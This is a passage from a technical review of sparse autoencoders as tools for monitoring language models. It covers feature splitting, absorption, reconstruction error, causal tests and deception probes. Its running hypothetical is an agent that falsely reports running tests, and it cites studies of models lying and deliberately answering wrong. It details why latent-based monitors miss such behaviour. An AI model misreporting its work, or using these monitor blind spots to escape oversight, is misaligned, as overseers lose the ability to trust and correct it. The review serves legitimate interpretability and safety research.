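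Another possible defence is that latents carry meaning in groups rather than individually. *Sanity Checks* tested this by classifying text from five latents at a time, and fully trained autoencoders beat those without full training by only 3.0–7.9%. The defence also doesn't fit common practice, since researchers usually label and steer latents one by one.

Other tests distinguish trained from random dictionaries more clearly. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites one in which researchers use a few latents to control which name a model uses to complete a sentence. A frozen decoder did much worse on this test than trained dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared a trained encoder with a random one of the same width and sparsity, using the latents from each to match related items such as formal mathematical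 statements. The trained SAE did better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other.

Beating random directions does not show that SAE training was necessary. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) built a dictionary for Gemma 3 4B directly from the model's unembedding matrix. In text classification, this dictionary kept 92–100% of a trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

Some of the close results may also reflect noisy tests. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs and the source of the classification test in *Sanity Checks*. Two of SAEBench's measures were unfit for comparing SAEs, and the others varied more between repeated runs on the same SAE than researchers had assumed.

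*Sanity Checks* presents its findings as criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs, and offers the frozen versions as a baseline for future work. The same baseline could help test a single label. A researcher who finds a promising deception latent could search a partly frozen dictionary for the latent that best matches the same examples. This check is useful because, with 73,728 latents to choose from, some will fit a small set of examples by chance.

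## Why a silent latent does not show that a behaviour is absent

A tested label helps a researcher interpret a latent when it fires, but most latents are silent on most tokens, and a monitor has to interpret that too. Suppose an agent reports that it ran a set of tests, and the latent labelled "deception" stays at zero throughout the report. Perhaps the model does not represent the report as false. Or perhaps it does, but the dictionary has split that representation among other latents, left it in the reconstruction error or never learned it.

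### Splitting

A narrow dictionary may have one latent for punctuation. A wider one has room for separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, and each of these can include the general punctuation direction in its own decoder direction. The comma latent can then represent both the comma and punctuation in general, so the general latent is no longer needed and may disappear. This is called feature splitting, and the eleven latents for San Francisco in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary are an example. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts. The rest are mostly sparser versions of concepts that the smaller one already had.

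In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured splitting using the first letter of a token, a property with a known right answer. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, they found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for a capital "L". To detect such cases, they trained a classifier on the best single latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They scored it by F1, which is high only if the classifier identifies most of the right tokens and few wrong ones. For "L", the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01.

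Splitting does little harm if the researcher finds all the latents involved, since a monitor can track several as easily as one. It becomes a problem when the researcher finds one latent and assumes it covers the whole behaviour. For example, a latent labelled "deception" might cover false alibis in crime stories, while a latent with a different label covers false progress reports.

### Absorption

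Absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent still exists and seems to work. Let $s$ and $t$ be orthogonal unit vectors, where $s$ is the model's direction for "starts with S" and $t$ is its direction for the word "short". The activation contains $s+t$ on the token "short", and $s$ but not $t$ on other words starting with S.

The natural dictionary has one latent for each direction, and both fire at strength 1 on "short", for a total activity of 2. But the SAE can also let the "short" latent write $s+t$ and let the "starts with S" latent read along $s-t$. On "short", the second latent's input is then

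$$(s-t)\cdot(s+t)=1-1=0,$$

so it stays silent while the "short" latent rebuilds the whole activation. On any other word starting with S, its input is $(s-t)\cdot s=1$, as before. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, and the total activity on "short" has fallen from 2 to 1. (If decoder directions must have length one, it falls to 1.41.)

Chanin and colleagues proved that the L1 penalty falls with every increase in absorption. If both features are present on a fraction $p$ of tokens and only $s$ on a fraction $q$, and $\delta$ measures the degree of absorption from 0 to 1, the expected activity is $p(2-\delta)+q$, which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but absorption frees a place among their active latents, which they can use to reduce the error elsewhere.

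In a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 latents for an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, one latent fires on tokens starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but is silent on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's is, but it is about five times as active as the first latent normally is, so it contributes about as much of that direction. When Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the word's first letter, removing the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's preference for S. Removing the latent had no significant effect once they had taken out its "starts with S" component. The model therefore represented and used the first letter even though the latent that seemed to stand for it was silent.

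To measure how common this is, they trained linear probes for the 26 letters and looked for tokens that a probe classified correctly but the letter's own latents missed. They counted a miss as absorption only if a single other latent clearly carried the letter's effect on the output. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens the probe classified correctly. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. On a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 40 active latents per token, Bussmann and colleagues report a rate of 0.49 for BatchTopK. Allowing more active latents only partly fixed the problem, because the first-letter latents then caught more of the right tokens but also fired on more of the wrong ones.

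A latent can also weaken without reaching zero. In an artificial test, Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general feature vary a little. The general latent fired at 1.00 when the specific feature was absent and at 0.22 when it was present, and it fell to zero when the general feature was somewhat weaker than usual. The general latent still dropped to 0.67 when the specific feature came with the general one only 95% of the time. A monitor that raises an alarm only when a latent exceeds some threshold would miss many of these cases.

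A feature can absorb a more general one only if it has its own latent, and features with their own latents tend to be common in the training text. A "deception" latent could therefore fire on unusual lies but stay silent on a common kind, such as false claims of having finished a task. The usual test of a latent's label would rarely catch this, because it picks inactive passages at random.

### Matryoshka SAEs

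Bussmann and colleagues changed the loss so that absorption no longer pays. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, orders its latents and trains several dictionaries at once, each containing all the smaller ones. With 65,536 latents, the main part of the loss is

$$L=\sum_{m}\lVert h-\hat h_{1:m}\rVert^2,\qquad m=2048,\ 6144,\ 14336,\ 30720,\ 65536,$$

where $\hat h_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone.

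Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes later. On the token "short", the smallest dictionary can't use the "short" latent. If its "starts with S" latent fires, it reconstructs $s$ and misses only $t$, for a squared error of 1. If that latent is silent, the error is 2. Training therefore keeps the "starts with S" latent active, even though the full dictionary could reconstruct this token without it.

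With a Matryoshka SAE at 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate fell from 0.49 to 0.05, and the SAE needed one latent per letter on average instead of three. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female names and words such as "she". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, that latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had gained its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but kept the general one intact. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse on Gemma 2 2B (70% of the variance explained, compared with 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

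How well Matryoshka training protects a concept from absorption depends on where the concept falls in the order of latents. The early latents are those that reduce the error on many tokens, and deception may be too rare in web text to get one. If "deception" and "false progress report" both come late and in the same group, no smaller dictionary contains the first without the second, and training again favours absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training does not guarantee that the same useful latents recur across training runs or sparsity levels. Matryoshka SAEs also missed most of the features in the artificial test where most features were rare.

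### Rare concepts and the reconstruction error

Splitting and absorption spread a concept's information over latents that do fire. A rare concept may have no latent at all. For example, the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has no latent for about 40% of London's boroughs. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work that makes latents for rare concepts more likely by sampling more text from the relevant domain and giving more weight to the activations with the largest errors, but this requires knowing which domain matters.

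Some features missing from the dictionary end up in the reconstruction error, which researchers have nicknamed dark matter. If feature $j$ has direction $W_j$ and no latent, the error will tend to contain $x_jW_j$. Since $x_j$ is roughly the dot product of the activation with $W_j$, a linear map from the activation should be able to predict that part of the error. If the error were noise unrelated to the activation, no such map would work.

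In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted these maps for public SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, using 150,000 activations and testing on 97,000 others. The maps predicted 15–72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE's width and sparsity. A linear probe on the activation predicted 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Wide SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens as narrow ones, so a researcher can find out in advance on which tokens a silent latent is the least reliable evidence that a behaviour is absent.

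In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the predictable part of the SAE error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the unpredictable remainder stayed about the same at a given sparsity. A better encoder barely reduced the remainder. When new SAEs were trained on each part, they explained less of the remainder, and the latents they learned from it were about five percentage points less interpretable. Engels and colleagues conclude that the remainder probably contains fewer features that still lack a latent, and that widening the dictionary may never remove it. It still affects the model's predictions, since both parts raised the prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size.

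Researchers can also train a linear probe on the reconstruction error, $h-\hat h$, to look for behaviours that no latent represents. Reconstructions can lose useful information, such as whether a user has harmful intentions.

### Features that are curves

A latent has one direction, but some concepts seem to need several. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on one circle and the months as points on another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to work out sums such as "two days after Monday". Specifying a point on a circle takes two coordinates, so no single latent can track it.

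An SAE could represent a curve cleanly in two ways. A small, fixed group of latents could span the space that contains the curve, with their values changing smoothly along it, or each latent could cover one stretch and be silent elsewhere. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B did neither cleanly. A manifold is a curve, surface or similar shape of higher dimension. The SAEs needed many more latents to reconstruct the curves than there are dimensions in the space the curves occupy. On the curve representing years, most of the SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which fire once every ten years, and others for the decade.

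This could matter for a behaviour that comes in degrees. If a model used a curve to represent its confidence that it is being tested, one latent might fire when confidence is low and fall silent when it is high. A researcher who had found only that latent would mistake high confidence for none. Finding the whole group of latents would prevent this mistake, but latents that cover different parts of the curve seldom fire together and need not have similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore grouped latents by how strongly the activity of one predicts the activity or silence of another. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. They regard the method as an unreliable workaround until there are dictionaries built for curves.

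However, points arranged in a circle do not prove that the model uses the space between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved the activation for a weekday around the circle in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if the model were switching among seven states. Mentioning a time of day shifted the activation towards a neighbouring day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Mentioning heavy rain shifted it by a similar amount. Activations for weekdays in ordinary web text did not fill the gaps either. Bhalla and colleagues had seen smooth changes when they steered between days, but they worked at a later layer, and Gupta and colleagues also found smoother changes close to the output. Seven separate latents may therefore be a fair description of weekdays,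 though nobody has shown the same for years or colours.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

An SAE's weights start as random numbers determined by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in this seed, using the same model and the same data in the same order. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in another to maximise the overall similarity of the pairs. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions had the same partner and each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. For an MLP layer in Llama 3 8B, 30% of the SAE's 131,000 latents were shared, and for an MLP layer in Pythia-160M, 42% of the SAE's 32,768 latents were shared.

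The unshared latents had lower label scores on average, but many were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87 on detection, while its closest match in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words.

Training more dictionaries helps only to a limited extent. About 35% of the latents in the Pythia dictionary were missing from all eight others, whereas only about 1% would have been if each latent had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each new dictionary. Even nine dictionaries together were evidently far from a complete list of what training can find. The latents that fired most often tended to be in all nine and the rarest in only one, although many unshared latents fired fairly often. Wider dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with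 an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model really uses. Bhalla and colleagues suggest a less pessimistic reading, in which dictionaries trained from different seeds divide the same curve at different points and are equally right. On either view, the lack of a latent for test awareness in one dictionary is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

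### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that dictionaries converge on a fixed set of features despite their differences, although Paulo and Belrose's results seem to suggest that dictionaries become less alike as they grow. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ features, which they call atoms, from a very large set. They prove that if the atoms occur in rich enough combinations, no other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer active latents. A dictionary with fewer latents in total would have to use at least twice as many at once on some inputs.

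Real dictionaries are much smaller than the full set of atoms. The theory's central result is that a dictionary of $m$ latents, trained with the right sparsity, finds the most common atoms first. It is guaranteed to recover atom $i$ if

$$p_i\ \ge\ C\sum_{j>m}p_j,$$

where $p_i$ is how often the atom occurs, the atoms are numbered from the most to the least common, and $C$ is a constant. An atom has to be common compared with everything that doesn't fit in the dictionary. The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall off as $1/i^2$, a million latents are guaranteed to recover only on the order of the thousand most common atoms, though dictionaries did much better in simulations.

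Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. One was that many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionary had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Another was that dictionaries trained on different data should share the features common in both datasets. These dictionaries shared 26–59% of their directions, while principal components fitted to the same data shared at most 15%.

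The third prediction is that a general latent lost to splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent fired on 88–100% of the words in each of four groups, those starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the broad latent fired on every "ah" word but only 24–39% of the words in the other three groups, which had latents of their own. With 131,072, a broad latent fired on 93–100% of each group, and all four groups also had narrow latents. The drop at 2,048 disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents as the largest. This suggests that tight sparsity causes much of the splitting, and that large ordinary dictionaries may not need a nested design.

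These results are compatible with the ones on seeds. About 3,000 latents from the dictionary of 4,096 persisted, making up just over 2% of the largest dictionary, and common features were more likely to persist. Neither study gives much reason to expect stable latents for rare features. A dictionary of any size also cannot separate two features that always occur together in its training text. For example, if tests and multiple-choice questions always appeared together in that text, "being tested" would not get its own latent.

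Both models in the study were embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for searching and comparing documents. They do not write text, so they have no behaviour of their own, such as refusing or deceiving, to represent. Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams as a natural next step. Chanin and colleagues studied residual streams and found more absorption in wider dictionaries, but their dictionaries had at most 65,000 latents. It is still unknown whether general latents return in larger dictionaries for a model that writes text.

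### Weighing a firing and a silence

Suppose a latent fires on a fraction $r$ of the cases where a behaviour is present and on a fraction $f$ of those where it is absent. By Bayes' rule, a firing multiplies the odds of the behaviour by $r/f$, and silence multiplies them by

$$\frac{1-r}{1-f}.$$

A latent might fire in half the cases where a behaviour is present, roughly what an absorption rate of 0.49 would allow, and in 1% of the cases where it is absent. If the behaviour had a 1% chance beforehand, firing would raise that to about 34%, while silence would lower it only to about 0.5%. Eliminating the false positives would make firing conclusive, but the probability after silence would barely change. Silence would cut the odds tenfold only if the latent fired in about 90% of the cases where the behaviour is present.

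When a latent fires, that is good evidence that the activation contains something the latent responds to, but weaker evidence that the model is engaging in the behaviour. In one of Peng and colleagues' smaller dictionaries, a latent fires on the word "transform", on electrical transformers and on the robots of the Transformers films. A deception latent with a clearer meaning still fires on novels about swindlers, which is a false alarm if the question is whether the model itself is deceiving someone.

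To make a silent latent stronger evidence that a behaviour is absent, a researcher can measure $r$ on varied examples where the behaviour is known to occur, look for split and absorbing latents in the examples the monitor misses, and add those latents to the monitor. The resulting estimate of $r$ holds only for cases similar to the examples. If nobody can produce the behaviour on purpose, researchers cannot measure $r$ and do not know how strongly a silent latent indicates absence.

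## Testing whether an active latent drives what the model does

Suppose a latent fires whenever an agent falsely reports that it ran a set of tests, and does not fire when such a report is true. The latent tracks the behaviour but may not cause it. It might represent that the test command failed, while the model produces the false report from other information. In that case, removing the latent would leave the report unchanged.

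A latent fires according to its encoder direction but affects later layers only through its decoder direction $v_i$. Suppose those layers select "passed" or "failed" by measuring the activation along a direction $w$. A latent with value $z_i$ contributes $z_i\,(v_i\cdot w)$ to that choice. If $v_i\cdot w$ is zero, the latent can fire on every false report without affecting any of them. If $v_i\cdot w$ is large but the encoder seldom activates the latent, pushing the activation along $v_i$ would produce false reports, even though the latent is inactive when the model produces them without intervention. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to change the latent's value and observe the effect on the output.

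### Ablation and the reconstruction error

Ablation sets a latent to zero and measures the change in the output. Let $D$ be the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions, so that $h=b+Dz+e$, where $e$ is the reconstruction error. To change the latents from $z$ to $z'$, the researcher keeps $e$ and uses

$$h'=b+Dz'+e=h+D(z'-z).$$

Setting a single latent to $\alpha$ gives $h'=h+(\alpha-z_i)\,v_i$, and ablation sets $\alpha=0$. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) write out this procedure in *Steering LLMs?* and take it from Templeton and colleagues' experiments on Claude.

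If the researcher keeps the error $e$ when editing a latent, any change in the output comes from the edit, because leaving the latents alone returns the original activation exactly. Running the model on the edited reconstruction alone, $b+Dz'$, also deletes $e$. Suppose the model's preference for "passed" over "failed" is 3.0 on the original activation, 2.0 on the reconstruction, and 1.8 on the reconstruction with the latent removed. The total drop is 1.2, but 1.0 of that comes from the missing error. The remaining 0.2 is the latent's effect when the error is missing, which may differ from its effect when the error is present.

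But when the error is kept, ablation can make a feature seem to matter less than it does, because it doesn't remove any part of the feature that the SAE has left in $e$ or that another latent has absorbed.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, ablated latents in GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the museum, Tom gave a coin to", where the right answer is the name that appears once. For each of the 16 names, an SAE with 1,024 latents, trained on the residual stream at the last token, had at least one latent that fired strongly when that name was the answer and weakly when it was the giver's. The model's score for the right name normally exceeded its score for the wrong one by about 3.7. Ablating one of the ten most selective latents reduced this gap by 0.67 on average when the latent's name was the answer, and by almost nothing otherwise.

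These latents had a specific effect, but its size depended on the wording. When Munigety changed the sentences to the form "it was Tom who handed a coin to", the latents fired nearly as strongly as before, but the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42. Among the ten latents, those that distinguished most sharply between the answer and the giver tended to have smaller effects (a correlation of −0.56), although ten is a small sample. The SAE was trained on only 2,000 sentences from the same template, so a general-purpose dictionary might behave differently.

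### Steering and clamping

Ablation tests whether the output depends on a latent that is already active, while steering tests whether strengthening the latent produces the behaviour. Clamping uses the formula above, and activation addition adds $\alpha v_i$ to the existing activation.

The main difficulty is choosing how strongly to push the latent. A weak push may do nothing, and a strong one can create an activation that the model would never produce, even if the researcher keeps the reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues list controls that include pushing in random directions by the same amount, using values that the latent reaches naturally, and measuring unrelated outputs. For the latent in the opening example, a researcher could take prompts on which the agent reports honestly and raise the latent to the level it reaches during false reports. If the agent then misreports, but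 doesn't after an equally large random push, the latent can probably cause false reports at levels it normally reaches.

### Gradient attribution

Ablating 50 active latents on each of 1,000 tokens would take 50,000 separate interventions. Gradient attribution estimates all their effects from one run of the model and one backward pass. Let $g$ be the output of interest, such as the preference for "passed" over "failed". Its gradient $\nabla_h g$ gives the rate at which $g$ changes with each entry of the activation. Ablating latent $i$ moves the activation by $-z_iv_i$, so the expected loss is

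$$g(h)-g(h-z_iv_i)\approx z_i\,(v_i\cdot\nabla_h g).$$

A latent's attribution is its value multiplied by the slope along its direction, so a value of 4 and a slope of 0.3 give an attribution of 1.2. Attribution ranks latents by their estimated influence instead of their activity.

The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same down to zero. Suppose the preference for "passed" rises until the latent reaches 1 and is flat beyond that. At a value of 3 the slope is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, although ablating the latent would remove the whole preference. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat attribution as a way to choose candidates for ablation and other interventions. It is especially useful in audits, where nobody knows beforehand which latents to test.

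### Unused paths and redundant ones

An edit can change the output as expected without showing how the model normally produces that output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) studies this problem for activation patching, which replaces part of the model's activation on one input with the corresponding part from another.

Lamsiyah and colleagues give a small example in which an activation has three entries and the output is the sum of the second and third. Input A gives $(2,0,1)$ and input B gives $(0,0,0)$, so the outputs are 1 and 0. The first entry differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is zero for both inputs. The third entry produces the difference between the outputs.

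Now let the researcher patch along $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, taking the value from A and putting it into B. A's value along $v$ is $\sqrt2$ and B's is zero, so B's activation becomes

$$\sqrt2\,v=(1,1,0).$$

The output rises to 1, as it does for A, even though the third entry is still zero. The patch has carried information from an entry that has no effect on the output into one that is normally inactive. Patching each entry separately reveals the problem, since the first and second each leave the output at 0 and only the third raises it to 1. A latent whose direction mixes these two kinds of component could pass a steering test in the same misleading way.

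Redundancy causes the opposite error. If either of two latents is enough to make the model write "passed", ablating just one changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters. Munigety ablated 15 name latents together, found that GPT-2 Small was still correct on 98% of sentences, and concluded that the model has redundant paths. The test was weaker than the number 15 suggests, because the most selective latents were for different names and few of them would have been strongly active on any one sentence. Even so, the model usually gave the right name without the latent that seemed to represent it.

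### Matching tests to claims

Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish four claims that researchers make about SAEs: that the SAE has recovered the true features, that a latent's label is accurate, that the latent is part of the mechanism behind a behaviour, and that it is useful for some task.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What may still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Learned directions match known ones in artificial data | The SAE also recovers the features of a real language model |
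| Meaning | The label predicts activity on new text, including near misses | The model uses the latent |
| Mechanism | Ablation and steering with the error kept, at natural strengths, plus tests of other paths | The same mechanism operates on other kinds of input |
| Usefulness | The latent does better than simpler methods, without serious side effects | The unedited model produces the behaviour this way |

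Successfully steering a model with a latent can directly support the claim that the latent is useful for control, but it is only part of the evidence that the latent belongs to the mechanism behind a behaviour. A latent may also belong to that mechanism and still be a poor tool for control, because the model has other ways to produce the behaviour. To say that a model is deceiving its user, a researcher needs evidence of both what the latent represents and its role in the mechanism.

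### Latents that steer without firing

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (July 2026) tested ablation and steering separately in a toy model with known features. The model compresses 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained two TopK SAEs with 128 latents each on the model's activations, a good one with $k=4$ and a deliberately poor one with $k=13$. Bal then matched each feature to the latent with the closest decoder direction, ignoring sign, and counted the feature as recovered if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90.

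In the final run, the good SAE recovered all 22 features and the poor one recovered 18. For two features in the good SAE and three in the poor one, the matching latent never fired when the feature was present on its own. Ablating a latent that isn't firing does nothing, so all five failed the test that Bal calls reading. All five passed the writing test, because steering along their decoder directions changed the intended feature 143 to 310 times as much as it changed the others on average.

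This happened because the toy model had stored pairs of features in opposite directions. Suppose one feature has direction $v$, the other has $-v$, and the SAE has one latent along $v$. The first feature gives this latent an input of 1, so it fires. The second gives it an input of −1, which the encoder sets to zero. But setting the latent to −1 by hand adds $-v$ to the activation and produces the second feature. If a language model stored "this report is true" and "this report is false" in opposite directions, a single latent might similarly fire for the first but not the second.

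The dissociation is real but narrower than it first appears. The steering that works is along the reverse of the latent's direction, and latents in these SAEs never take negative values unaided. The five cases also come from only three distinct pairs of features, two of which occur in both SAEs. Bal's headline figure, that up to 77% of recovered features are inert, is also misleading because it refers to 17 of the 22 matched pairs in an earlier run of the poor SAE, and the text identifies only one of the 17 as meeting the 0.90 threshold.

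Bal also audited one layer of GPT-2 Small, using sets of prompts for 83 concepts. Only seven latents met a lower threshold of 0.5, too few to estimate a rate, and one of them never fired on its concept. The audit ran the model on reconstructions without adding back the error, so its ablation results apply to a somewhat altered GPT-2.

### Detection and steering in AxBench

Tests on larger models also find that tracking a concept and producing it do not always go together. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope latents for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, a language model wrote examples with and without it. The test examples included difficult negatives that used a related word in another sense.

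The detection score is the chance that a passage containing the concept ranks above one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, the researchers changed the model's activations while it answered ordinary instructions. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer without the concept scores 0 even if its other two ratings are 2. An answer rated 1 for the concept and 2 for the others scores 1.5.

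| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE latent chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. Choosing latents with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but their steering score fell slightly. The result for ReFT-r1 shows that one direction can both detect and steer reasonably well if it is trained to do both.

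Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to the labels, which tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this by labelling latents differently. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, with topic tags assigned by users, to find latents in Gemma 2 9B whose activity predicted each tag. They kept the best 50 matches and chose a steering strength for each. For several forums, steering with these latents worked about as well as AxBench's version of LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but overall it worked less well than prompting.

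Most of this success remained when Jørgensen and Hansen chose latents only by how well they predicted the tags, without checking the latents' effect on the output. That seems to conflict with AxBench, where better detection did not improve steering. One likely reason is that AxBench required a latent for every concept on its list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the clearest matches and drop the rest. Their results show that some latents have the effects expected from their labels, but not that a typical latent does.

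### Controlling the output language

*CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of making a model answer in a chosen language. The benchmark has 70 questions in each of 32 languages, and its score combines a rating for using the right language with a rating for answering the question. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that on Llama 3.1 8B, a direction computed from average activations scored 84.5, while the corresponding direction from SAE latents scored 42.3.

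The gap is large, but the SAE may not be the only reason for it. The best direct method edited layer 20, while the best SAE method edited layer 25, and SAEs were available for only some layers. The comparison supports choosing a direct method for this task, but the language latents may still play a part in the model's normal choice of language.

### Do more interpretable latents steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs to see whether good label scores predict good steering. They used five SAE designs at six levels of sparsity on one middle layer each of Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents. For each SAE, they scored the labels of 1,000 latents and tested steering on 100 of them, using AxBench's scoring.

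Kendall's tau between the SAEs' rankings by label score and by steering was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. A tau of 1 means two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. If two of these SAEs are picked at random, the one with the better label scores also steers better about 65% of the time. The link was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active latents per token, and disappeared for those with several hundred.

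Many latents hardly affect the output, so Wang and colleagues next selected the latents whose amplification most changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. This raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. They tried several groups of latents per SAE and kept the best group, which may have inflated the gain. Among the selected latents, Kendall's tau fell to 0.08, and its interval included zero.

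The study ranks whole dictionaries, so its results don't show whether a well-labelled latent steers better than a poorly labelled one in the same dictionary. Its steering test also gives higher scores to latents that insert a recognisable concept into an answer. A latent for "my report is false" might score badly because it has no particular words to insert, yet still help produce an agent's false report. Testing that would require ablating the latent on the report itself.

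## Detecting a known behaviour, compared with linear probes

A detector needs a signal that is usually present when the behaviour occurs and usually absent otherwise, whether or not that signal causes the behaviour. A researcher who has examples of an agent falsely reporting that it ran tests can look for such a signal among an SAE's latents. The obvious alternative is a linear probe trained on the same examples, which doesn't require an SAE, so the SAE is worth the extra work only if it makes fewer mistakes, especially on new kinds of input, or has another advantage, such as a smaller detector.

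### Building a detector

The researcher first runs the model on labelled examples, here true and false reports that are otherwise as similar as possible, and saves the activations. The researcher then chooses a layer by comparing detectors on examples kept out of training. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that a positive example ranks above a negative one. AxBench also used AUROC for detection.

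The best depth for a probe depends on the behaviour. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested deception probes at two layers of Mistral Small 3.1, about a fifth and two-thirds of the way through the model. When the model had been told to convince the user of something false about itself, an ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.76 at the earlier layer and 0.84 at the later one. When the model deliberately gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics, the AUROC fell from 0.64 at the earlier layer to only 0.31 at the later one.

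To choose latents, researchers often rank them by the difference between their average values on positive and negative examples, $|\bar z_i^{+}-\bar z_i^{-}|$. They keep the top $k$ and fit a classifier to those:

$$s=w_0+\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i z_i.$$

A linear probe has the same form but uses the entries of the activation instead of the latents. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that this ranking can favour latents with large values. A latent that averages 20 on false reports and 18 on true ones ranks above one that averages 1 on false reports and 0 on true ones, even if the second separates the two groups much better.

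A report has many tokens but needs one score. Suppose a latent has the value 4 on the word "passed" and zero on the other 99 tokens. Its value is 0 at the last token, 0.04 on average and 4 at its maximum, so the maximum preserves a brief signal best. It also gives a long text more chances to cause a false alarm. An attention probe instead learns which tokens to weight:

$$s=\sum_t a_t\,(v\cdot h_t),\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{q\cdot h_t}}{\sum_u e^{q\cdot h_u}}.$$

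Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $v$ is the direction that scores it, and $q$ is a second learned direction that determines how much each token counts.

Finally, the researcher sets a threshold using examples without the behaviour, then tests the detector on kinds of input not used in any of these choices. Measuring a low false alarm rate takes a lot of data, because at a rate of 0.1%, even 10,000 examples without the behaviour would produce only about 10 false alarms.

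When positive examples are much scarcer than negative ones, adding many negative ones can help. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect lies that Llama 3.3 70B told under pressure, with 1 to 10 examples of lying. With 340 honest examples, the AUROC of their five best probes was on average 0.055 higher than with equal numbers of lies and honest answers. The share of lies caught at a 1% false alarm rate rose by only 0.034.

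### Rare behaviours and false alarms

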